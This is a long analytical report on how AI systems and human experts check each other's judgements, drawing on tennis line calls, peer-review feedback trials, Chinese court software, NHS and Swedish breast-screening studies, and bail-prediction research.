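All these results concern umpires' first calls. Players challenged roughly 45 per cent of wrong "out" calls and 42 per cent of wrong "in" calls, which implies that the share of close calls that were wrong and stayed wrong fell from about 14 to about 7 per cent. Most of the benefit came from corrections, and very little from better umpiring. More than half of the wrong calls stood because the checking system, though nearly perfect, could correct a call only when a player challenged it.

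Umpires' mistakes are easier to count than mistakes in most workplaces. A ball is either in or out, the answer is available within seconds, and the sport accepts Hawk-Eye's reading as correct. Umpires also know nothing important that the cameras miss. A caseworker, however, may know something the machine doesn't, such as that a claimant's partner has moved out, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show who is wrong.

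The comparison has weaknesses even within tennis. The "before" figures come from only seven tournaments, and too few later tournaments went without review to serve as a control group. However, training and the pool of umpires stayed stable, which rules out two obvious alternative explanations.

The exact percentages are unlikely to hold in other settings, but people there may well respond to unequal penalties in the same way. If software publicly exposed every cancer a radiologist missed but none of her needless recalls, she would have good reason to recall more healthy women.

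### Wimbledon without line judges

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an enhanced version of Hawk-Eye, which called the lines itself. Players could no longer challenge calls, and officials had no video review. On 6 July, during a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, an operator accidentally switched the tracking off.

According to the All England Club's statement in Gulf News' *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, the electronic line-calling system was off on one side of the court for a full game and missed three calls. The chair umpire, unaware of the fault, made two of the calls himself. On the third, Kartal was one point from losing the game when she hit a ball well long. The umpire stopped play, consulted the review official and ordered the point replayed. Kartal won the point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova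 won the match.

Wimbledon's electronic line-calling system makes no call when a ball lands in, so the umpire could not tell whether it had judged a ball in or was off. According to Fendrich's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (2025), two other officials should have told him that it was off. The club also had 50 operators watching 144 screens, according to BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025), but the system still missed three calls. The umpire had the authority to call the third ball out, but the club's chief executive assumed that he had not seen it well enough.

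The club insisted that Hawk-Eye was not AI and had worked perfectly, and blamed human error, but Almog and colleagues describe Hawk-Eye as a machine-learning system. Either way, the people and the technology depended on each other, and the club had removed the line judges, who would have noticed at once that the system had gone silent.

The club responded by stopping operators from switching off the tracking manually. This prevents the same mistake, but the tracking could still fail for another reason, and a visible signal that the system is running would also help with that. For 2026 the club announced video review on six courts, with no limit on requests. The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026) lists the examples the club gave. They were chair umpires' judgements on matters such as double bounces and players touching the net,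 and did not include the machine's line calls.

### AI feedback to peer reviewers

The largest trial of AI feedback on expert judgement took place at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) built a tool that checked reviews for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The tool could send referees private suggestions an hour after they submitted a review. Referees could ignore the suggestions, and the tool did not change reviews and had no access to the paper's scores.

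Two language models drafted suggestions separately. A third merged their lists, a fourth removed anything wrong or petty, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. Automated tests then checked the result. If the result failed twice, the tool sent nothing.

The researchers randomly assigned 22,467 of 44,831 reviews to the feedback group, and 18,946 of those received suggestions. Most of the rest of that group were already good enough. Referees updated 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 per cent of reviews in the control group. They adopted about one in six suggestions, according to a count by another language model.

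The reviews became more detailed, but the trial gives little evidence that the verdicts became more accurate. Two AI researchers preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, without knowing which version was which. But Thakkar and colleagues had drawn those pairs from reviews whose referees had adopted most of the suggestions. Average scores did not change significantly. Acceptance rates were 32.3 per cent for papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

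This is roughly what one would expect from the design. Nearly all the tool's suggestions were for referees to be more specific. It rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because it could do so only when the mistake was certain and it could quote the passage that proved it. This restriction protected referees from false accusations but left most errors of substance unflagged.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 referees and interviewed nine. On average, respondents found the AI feedback relevant but not especially constructive, and there was no sign that it made them feel less accountable for their reviews. More experienced referees were less likely to revise, but the survey does not show whether they needed the advice less or resisted it more. About 57 per cent of respondents had revised a review, roughly twice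 the rate in the trial, so the sample probably over-represents people who engaged with the tool.

Conferences have since given AI systems a larger role in peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that all 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26 received an AI review, which gave no score or recommendation. Because every paper received one, nobody can compare the decisions with those on similar papers without an AI review. The survey also cites a randomised experiment on 31,020 manuscripts in which AI feedback to authors raised the share revised within a month by 12.55 per cent relative to the control group.

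*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of rules on referees' own use of language models, held at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. The trial randomly assigned some papers and referees either to a ban or to a policy that allowed help with understanding papers and polishing text. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 26.5 to 27 per cent under each policy. Rule-breaking weakened the comparison, as 22.5 per cent of survey respondents under the ban admitted using a model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 per cent reported at least one forbidden use.

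If a referee has let a language model find a paper's weaknesses, a second model that checks the review is not checking an independent human judgement, and the two models may miss the same problems.

### Similar cases in Chinese courts

Judges' decisions are harder to check, because a judge who departs from the usual answer may be right to do so. In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions on searching for similar cases, meaning decided cases that resemble the pending one in basic facts, disputed points and legal questions. Judges must search when clear rules are lacking, when a case goes to a judges' meeting or an adjudication committee, or when a senior judge with supervisory powers requires it. They must follow the court's official "guiding cases" unless newer law conflicts with them, while other decisions serve only as a reference.

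Software does much of the searching and recommends cases to judges. Some courts have added programs that check a judge's draft judgment against earlier ones and warn when it departs too far from them. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI keep formal power with judges, who make the decisions and are responsible for them, and allow AI output to be used only for reference.

The argument for such a check is equal treatment. Two people who commit the same theft in different towns should receive similar sentences, but no judge can know what thousands of colleagues have decided. An unexplained departure may indicate carelessness, prejudice or a bribe. Under the 2020 opinions, a court must also say in its reasons whether it followed a guiding case that a party has cited, which gives litigants a specific point to argue on appeal.

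The main argument against software that warns judges when a decision departs from those in similar cases is that it could undermine judicial independence. Earlier judgements may share a mistake, and a system that warns only about departures will never flag a judge who repeats it. Deciding which cases are similar is itself a legal judgement. Software may match two thefts by the value of the goods, while a judge may think it matters more that one defendant was stealing food.

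Who receives the warning also matters. If only the judge sees it, she can reconsider her decision and still keep it. If it also goes to the court president, who has influence over her career, following the average becomes the safe choice even when she has good reasons to depart from it. This is a particular concern in China, where senior colleagues already supervise judges closely. A less intrusive system would ask the judge for a short explanation. Courts could then compare how often appeals succeed against explained departures and against ordinary judgments.

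### The surveillance objection

A system that checks every decision also builds a record of every mistake, which an employer can use to set targets, discipline staff or choose whom to dismiss. Staff who expect this may focus on avoiding being flagged.

Kim and colleagues report that ICML 2026 hid instructions in papers to catch peer reviewers who broke the rules by giving the papers to language models, and rejected those reviewers' own submissions. They also cite a test of five AI-text detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often misclassified human reviews polished by a model as machine-written. At that scale, even a low false-positive rate would mean hundreds of wrongful accusations.

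Monitoring may sometimes improve work. Almog and colleagues cite a study of call centres in which many employees shirked less when their employer monitored them more. But effort is easier to monitor than judgement, and a caseworker who makes a difficult exception may look much like a careless one. It is also unclear whether people react to a machine as they would to a human supervisor, a question that Almog and colleagues leave open.

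A better response is to keep correction separate from appraisal. The men's tennis tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during the study, and at ICLR only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback. This separation helps, but the umpires changed how they made calls even though their careers were not at stake. Almog and colleagues suspect the cause was shame and embarrassment, since Hawk-Eye corrected umpires in front of a crowd. Private correction would therefore be kinder and might distort decisions less.

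A benefit office could let caseworkers see and answer the AI system's flags on their own decisions, while managers saw only totals for the whole team. Managers could not then spot someone who dismissed every flag unread. Auditors could catch this by occasionally sampling individual responses, after telling staff what they would look for.

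## Settling disagreements between people and AI systems

A person and an AI system that judge the same case separately will sometimes reach different answers, and their organisation needs a rule for what to do next. It can:

- act if either of them flags the case;
- act only if both flag it;
- send discordant cases, meaning those on which they differ, to arbitration.

Acting on a single flag makes sense when a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, and requiring two does when the action is hard to undo, such as stopping someone's benefit. Arbitration takes more work because someone has to review the case again, but it lets an organisation act on a well-founded flag and ignore a mistaken one.

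Arbitration is useful if the arbiters can tell correct flags from mistaken ones. When they see only cases where the person and the AI system disagree, upholding every flag gives the same result as acting on a single flag, and dismissing every flag gives the same result as requiring two. Arbiters therefore can't catch more true cases than the single-flag rule or raise fewer false alarms than the two-flag rule, but good arbiters can come close to both limits.

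Some organisations let an AI system trigger a discussion but leave the final decision to people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. People then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

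### Shared blind spots

If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the true cases, the chance that both miss the same one is:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The term m₁m₂ is the chance of a joint miss if the misses are independent. The rest of the formula is the amount by which the actual chance exceeds m₁m₂. It equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of the two misses, where a yes-or-no event with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

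Suppose a person and an AI system each miss 20 per cent of true cases. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of true cases get past both. If the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, 12 per cent get past both, three times as many. If ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same cases, and the second checker finds nothing new. A negative correlation is ideal for mutual review. In this example, if ρ were −0.25, each would catch every case the other missed.

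The same formula applies to false alarms. The table is based on the assumptions that each checker also flags 10 per cent of non-cases, and that arbiters uphold 75 per cent of correct flags and dismiss 75 per cent of mistaken ones. For simplicity, it uses the same ρ for misses and false alarms.

| Rule | True cases caught (ρ = 0) | Non-cases acted on (ρ = 0) | True cases caught (ρ = 0.5) | Non-cases acted on (ρ = 0.5) |
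|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Act if either flags | 96% | 19% | 88% | 14.5% |
| Act only if both flag | 64% | 1% | 72% | 5.5% |
| Arbitrate discordant cases | 88% | 5.5% | 84% | 7.8% |

Arbitration beats a single checker on both counts in either scenario, but by less when the checkers share blind spots.

Shared errors are also hard to notice, because they look like agreement. If 100 of 1,000 cases are true, the two checkers disagree on 194 cases when their errors are independent and on only 97 when ρ is 0.5. A manager who saw disagreements fall by half might conclude that both checkers were improving. Arbiters would not correct this impression, because they never see cases that nobody flagged. Someone has to examine a sample of those cases to find what both checkers missed.

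People and AI systems will inevitably make some of the same errors, because some cases are difficult for everyone. An organisation has more control over the other causes of shared errors. Errors overlap more if both checkers rely on the same out-of-date register, if the AI system learned from the decisions of the people it now checks, or if one checker sees the other's answer too early.

### Blinding, order and disclosure

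A reader is blinded if she forms her judgement without seeing anyone else's. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five breast-screening services in the National Health Service (NHS). In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. An AI system that receives only the images is always blinded. Replacing an unblinded second reader with such a system should therefore produce more disagreements, some of them over cases where the human would have deferred to the first reader.

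Without blinding, order matters, because whoever judges first can influence the other without being influenced in return. A radiologist who sees the AI system's marks before the scan may look mainly where the marks are. If she reads the scan first and records her opinion, the marks can still change her mind, but anyone who checks the record can see that she changed it.

Telling reviewers that a judgement came from a machine can help them, because machines and people typically make different errors. In the Strasbourg study, second readers corrected more errors when they knew who or what had read first. However, a reviewer who has seen many false alarms from a machine may start to discount all of its flags.

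One procedure gets the benefits of independence and of discussion by taking them in turn:

1. The person and the AI system appraise the case separately, and each appraisal includes its grounds.
2. Someone compares the appraisals, including the grounds as well as the verdicts.
3. A person who has both appraisals adjudicates the differences.

Comparing the reasons behind verdicts is worth the effort because two matching verdicts can conceal a disagreement. A radiologist and an AI system may both recommend recalling a woman, but because of different spots in the same breast, and perhaps no more than one of those spots is cancer. A caseworker may doubt a claim because a payslip is missing, while the claim's risk score is high because of an old address.

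### The NHS arbitration study

Earlier research on AI as a second reader mostly left out arbitration or simulated it with assumptions about what arbiters would do. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) asked real arbiters to decide the cases.

They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016, and could analyse 45,602 of them. Nearly all the rest had breast implants, images that needed repeating or a non-standard number of images, which the AI system could not process. The researchers knew which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. There were 723, in three groups:

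- 352 had screen-detected cancers, which the original screening had found.
- 136 had interval cancers, which came to light through symptoms before the next screening.
- 235 had next-round cancers, which the next screening found about three years later.

Each woman's case went through two versions of the process. The human arm used the two readers' original decisions. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with a Google AI system, which marks suspicious areas with boxes. The researchers then applied each centre's own arbitration rule. Centre 1 sent a case to arbitration only if the two readings differed for either breast. Centre 2 sent every case that one or both readers had marked for recall.

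Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers carried out 8,732 arbitrations. Each pair first looked at the woman's current mammograms and any from the previous round. In the human arm, they then saw both readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI system's boxes together, with no score showing how confident the system was. The pair then agreed on a decision and drew a box around any area that worried them. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

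The figures before arbitration show what would have happened if the centres had acted on a single flag.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers recalled | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers recalled | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers recalled | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers recalled (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
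| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The overall sensitivities look low because they also count cancers found up to three years after the first mammogram, some of which may not have been visible on it. The 100 per cent in the human arm follows from the definition, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original readers led to its discovery.

After arbitration, the AI arm was as good as the human arm. Its sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher (confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) and its specificity was 0.3 points higher. Warren and colleagues had decided in advance to call the AI arm non-inferior if it was convincingly less than five points worse on each measure. That margin is very wide for specificity, where a five-point fall would more than double the number of women recalled, and the researchers accept that they could have used a narrower one. However, the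 observed difference was so small that the width of the margin hardly matters.

The AI system and the first reader together flagged 44 of the 136 women with interval cancers, but only 12 of them were still recalled after arbitration. So although the AI system had seemed able to find many cancers early, it ended up finding very few more than two human readers did.

### Why arbiters overruled correct recalls

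Arbiters overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. Specialists outside the study had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93.

| What the AI system had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
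| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, the AI system correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong area. An arbiter who examined that area and found nothing suspicious had good reason to dismiss the flag. It would therefore be unfair to count all 93 cases as mistakes by the arbiters, or to give the AI system full credit for 93 early finds.

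The other 48 are harder to explain. False boxes may have distracted the arbiters, as there were 1.27 per woman among the 93, compared with 0.52 among all the women with cancer. Earlier mammograms may also have misled them. Three-quarters of the 93 had earlier images, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI arm. The AI system does not use earlier images, so an arbiter who saw no change since the last round could easily conclude that the system had flagged something old and harmless. After the study, 12 of 21 arbiters said the AI system was unreliable in cases with earlier images, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications.

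The arbiters overruled the AI system's recommendation to recall these 93 women with cancer, but they also overruled it for 2,307 women without cancer. This removed 74 per cent of the system's 3,124 false alarms, or about 25 for each woman with cancer who was not recalled. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how one weighs a needless hospital visit against a later diagnosis, and on how many of the 93 cancers doctors could have confirmed at the time.

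The before-and-after figures also suggest a limit to what arbitration can do. In the AI arm, arbitration upheld 93 per cent of recalls of women with screen-detected cancers, but 25 per cent of recalls of women with interval or next-round cancers, about the same as the 27 per cent it upheld for women without cancer. In the human arm, the shares for the latter two groups were also close, at 41 and 40 per cent.

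Interval and next-round cancers are by definition ones that the original readers and arbiters let through, which partly explains why similar specialists let most of them through again. But these are also the cancers where an AI system can help most. If arbiters uphold a flag only when they can see the problem themselves, the system can help them catch what they overlooked, but not what they are unable to recognise.

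Warren and colleagues suggest making the flags more persuasive by stating the type of abnormality and the system's confidence in each box, taking earlier images into account and marking fewer harmless areas. They also mention sending women straight to recall when the AI system is very confident, which would avoid arbitration but give the system more power. Another option is to gather more evidence through extra imaging or an earlier appointment, so that arbiters don't have to choose between recalling a woman on grounds they can't see and leaving her for three years. Similarly, a benefit office could ask a claimant for one more document before deciding whether the caseworker or the AI system was right.

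The study cannot show whether arbiters distrusted the AI system simply because it was a machine. They always knew when a case came from the AI arm, and they did not record a decision before seeing the boxes. The human readers made their decisions before the AI system was in use, so those decisions do not reflect any effect of being checked by a machine. Only one of the 22 arbiters had used AI before, and experience might change how they respond to it, in either direction.

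### How much the errors overlapped

The two NHS studies allow a rough estimate of ρ. Kelly and colleagues tested the same AI system without arbitration, and it missed about 39 per cent of all cancers at the two centres in the arbitration study. The first reader there must have missed at least 44 per cent, because the two human readers together missed that many. The first reader probably missed no more than 56 per cent, the average for first readers across all five services. If the errors had been independent, the share of cancers missed by both the first reader and the AI system would have been between 17 and 22 per cent. Warren and colleagues report that it was 34.6 per cent, which implies a ρ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

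Much of this overlap probably comes from cancers that were too small at the time for any reader to see. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to multiply two miss rates together to predict how safe a pair of checkers will be.

Two human readers also overlap in the cancers they catch. Before arbitration, they jointly caught 55.7 per cent of cancers, while the first reader and the AI system caught 65.4 per cent. Some of that gain came from the AI system flagging more cases, which also raised more false alarms, so the gain isn't purely due to the reader and the AI system missing different cancers.

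### The effect of the arbitration rule

The rule for settling disagreements affects how people judge cases before any disagreement arises. At centre 2, where a panel reviewed every recall, at least one reader wanted to recall 11.2 per cent of women without cancer. At centre 1, where two matching recalls sent a woman directly to further tests, the figure was 6.4 per cent. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference to the centres' arbitration practices. Readers who are in doubt can recall a woman more easily if colleagues will look at her case again. After arbitration, the centres had almost the same specificity.

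The AI system performed similarly at both centres but had different effects because their rules differed. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at centre 1 and by 22 per cent at centre 2, which already arbitrated many cases. Centre 1 gained more from the change. Its overall recall rate fell from 4.3 to 3.7 per cent, while centre 2's hardly changed. This is probably because two human readers at centre 1 often agreed on a mistaken recall, which then went ahead without review. The AI system disagreed with the first reader more often, so more of those recalls went to arbiters, who could stop them.

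### Reading time

Replacing the second reader halves the number of ordinary readings but adds arbitrations, which take longer. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

| | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readings | 91,204 | 45,602 | −50% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 | +53% |
| Total, counting an arbitration as five readings | 108,449 | 72,017 | −34% |

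The paper reports a 40 per cent saving in reading time, but its own counts give 34 per cent, as the last row shows. One gets 40 per cent only by subtracting the extra arbitration time from the readings saved and dividing by the human arm's ordinary readings, without its arbitration time. The same omission explains the paper's figures for the separate centres, 36 and 44 per cent, which should be about 33 and 34 per cent. Women whose images the AI system can't process still need two human readers, and counting their readings reduces the overall saving to about 31 per cent.

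Kelly and colleagues used the same weighting for five services and did include those women. They found a saving of 32.1 per cent, which follows from their counts and is close to the corrected figure.

The weighting comes from a 2005 study of an older kind of detection software, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading took 25. Arbiters who have to examine the boxes marked by the AI system may need more time, but an arbitration would have to take about 25 times as long as a reading to cancel out the saving across the two centres. A bigger practical problem is that radiographers in some services read mammograms but do not arbitrate, so the AI system would save them time while adding work for a scarcer group of staff.

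### The companion study

Kelly and colleagues compared the AI system with first readers on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The system caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first readers 43.7 per cent, but the system's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 per cent against 95.2 per cent. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers but marked the exact location in only 58 per cent of those, or about one in seven of all interval cancers.

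They then simulated replacing one of the two human readers with AI. The new pair flagged 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that the human pair had flagged. This large net gain is equivalent to a rise of 18 to 20 per cent in cancers detected, depending on a service's arbitration rule. But these cancers would have gone to arbitration or further tests, and the study did not ask arbiters what they would have decided. In the arbitration study, nearly all of the AI arm's advantage disappeared at the next step, so results from this stage alone can be misleading.

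In a second phase, the AI system ran at 12 screening sites in 2023 and 2024 without influencing any decision. The researchers had set its threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall, using images from about 2016. At this threshold, the system was far too sensitive. It would have recalled 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while first readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. Newer X-ray equipment was probably part of the reason. In the older data, the system's recall rate was 10.9 per cent on images from a newer machine and 6.3 per cent on those from its predecessor.

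After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first readers'. One service met that target, with a recall rate of 6.7 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent for the first readers. The other remained well above it, at 10 per cent compared with 4.7 per cent.

A threshold that is off by this much would overwhelm arbiters with disagreements, most of them false alarms, and they would learn to dismiss the system's flags. An organisation that sends disagreements to arbitration therefore has to count them from the first week. The count is available long before anyone knows which women have cancer, though it does not show whether the flags are right.

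### MASAI and the number of readers

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI at an earlier point, to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The system scored every mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. That is roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which matches the 44 per cent reduction in screen reading that the trial reported.

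*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of 105,934 women. The trial randomly assigned them to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists, and followed them for two years to count interval cancers.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
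|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced these results as "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20 per cent, and it did. This is good evidence that screening with far fewer human readings was not much worse at preventing interval cancers, but whether it was better remains uncertain.

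The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs careful interpretation. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of that number and the interval cancers. It leaves out next-round cancers, which is the main reason it is so much higher than in the NHS study. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Chance aside, most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises sensitivity but leads to needless treatment. The panel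 leans towards a real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI is stronger evidence than the NHS studies on whether an arrangement is safe, since the researchers assigned women to groups at random and the radiologists made real decisions about them. It is less informative about how people and the AI system settle a disagreement, because women in the AI group got both the scoring and the marks. Its results therefore don't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of showing readers where to look.

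Its design also makes shared blind spots more harmful. If the AI system misses a cancer, the low score means that only one radiologist reads the scan, probably without a mark to guide her. The interval cancer rate suggests that this did not happen often enough to cancel out the benefits. But the trial used mammography equipment from a single manufacturer (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), and the NHS experience shows that the same AI system can behave very differently on another machine. Sweden also screens most women every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, whereas England invites them every three years. If the AI system and the only radiologist both missed a cancer, a woman in England would therefore wait considerably longer for the next chance to find it.

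## How evidence tests both human and AI judgements

An arbiter can settle a disagreement and still be wrong. To learn how often people, AI systems and final decisions are right, an organisation needs an independent answer to compare them with. It often has to wait for that answer, as the NHS researchers did for later cancer diagnoses. The scoring takes four steps:

1. The person records a judgement before seeing the AI system's.
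2. The AI system's judgement goes on file, along with the version of the software that produced it.
3. Staff record the final decision separately.
4. Once the outcome is known, an analyst scores all three against it.

Suppose a benefit office does this for 1,000 claims, and auditors later establish which of them were valid.

| Whose first judgement was right | Claims | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|
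| Both | 720 | 720 |
| Only the caseworker's | 80 | 60 |
| Only the AI system's | 130 | 78 |
| Neither | 70 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 858 |

The caseworkers were right on 800 claims, the AI system was right on 850, and the final decisions were right on 858. If the office had kept only the final decisions, it would know that 85.8 per cent were right, but not why. The separate records show that caseworkers switched to the AI system's answer on 78 of the 130 claims where only the AI system was right, and on 20 of the 80 where only the caseworker was right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given 930 correct decisions.

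The caseworkers and the AI system agreed on 790 claims, 70 of which both got wrong. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, though it is tempting to use because it can be measured immediately. With yes-or-no answers, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and a system that is right 85 per cent of the time could agree on anything from 65 to 95 per cent of cases. Agreement also rises when people copy the system's answers.

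### Missing outcomes in bail decisions

Many decisions can't be tested by waiting for the outcome, because outcomes are seen only for cases decided one way. This is called the selective-labels problem. For example, if an American judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he comes back for his hearing, but if she jails him, nobody learns whether he would have.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the problem formally. Let Y = 1 mean that a defendant fails to appear, X the information in the defendant's file, and D = 1 the judge's decision to release the defendant. A court wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for all defendants with the same information, but the data give only P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk for those among them whom a judge released.

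The rate at which released defendants fail to appear can differ from the rate for all defendants with the same file if judges notice things that the file omits. For example, a judge might see 200 defendants with identical files and jail the 100 who seem evasive in court. If 10 of the other 100 fail to appear, a model trained on these records would estimate the risk at 10 per cent. But if 40 of the jailed defendants would also have failed to appear, the true figure for the group is 25 per cent.

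A common correction gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. It works only if every kind of defendant has some chance of release, because if judges always jail a certain kind, there are no similar released defendants to weight. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

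Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested how much the missing outcomes matter, using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01 per cent of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. The researchers trained three types of model under each of five approaches to detained defendants:

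- keep the records as they are, which assumes that all of them would have appeared if released;
- assume that none of them would have appeared;
- leave them out;
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them;
- give each of them an outcome based on the most similar released defendants.

The choice of approach changed the models' predictions, sometimes more than the choice of model did. Where the outcome was known, all the models scored about the same, between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, so known outcomes could not show which approach was right. The low scores also suggest that court files are a weak basis for predicting who will fail to appear.

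### Judges compared with predictions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with a machine-learning model. In one simulation, following the model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. These gains could be made while also reducing racial disparities.

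To deal with the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues relied partly on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, so the researchers could observe how some of the people a strict judge would jail behave when a lenient judge releases them.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them fail to appear. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 112 fail to appear. An algorithm then chooses to also jail 100 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released. If 50 of those 100 were among the 135 who failed to appear, then 85 of the remaining 800 fail to appear, which is better than the strict judge's 112. The outcomes for all 800 are known because the lenient judge released them.

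This comparison can only test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did. A simulation that releases people whom even lenient judges jailed has to estimate what those people would have done, typically from how released defendants with similar records behaved. If judges jailed these people for good reasons that the records omit, the simulation will make the algorithm look better than it is.

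### Bounds instead of a single guess

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for judges' mistakes that can use a range of possibilities for what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose that lenient judges jail 10 per cent of a group of similar defendants, and another 18 per cent of the group are released and fail to appear in court. If everyone had been released, the share failing to appear would have been between 18 per cent, if all the jailed defendants had appeared, and 28 per cent, if none had.

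A stricter judge sees the same kind of defendants. She jails 30 per cent of them, and 9 per cent of all defendants go free and fail to appear. The people she jailed must account for the remaining 9 to 19 percentage points, so between 30 and 63 per cent of them would have failed to appear if released.

Such bounds can be enough to reveal a mistake. A judge who estimates risk accurately and weighs it consistently should jail people at higher risk than those she releases. Suppose 40 per cent of the people she releases from one group fail to appear in court, while at most 25 per cent of those she jails from another group would have failed to appear if released. She has misjudged the risk, unless she has some other reason to treat the groups differently.

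Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. They found that at least 20 per cent of these judges made systematic mistakes about the risk that a defendant would fail to appear. The share was as high as 32 per cent under some assumptions about which characteristics could affect a judge's preferences as well as her estimate of risk.

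These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Their clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. The test found no mistakes in the middle of the range. An AI system that checked only borderline cases would therefore have missed the clearest mistakes.

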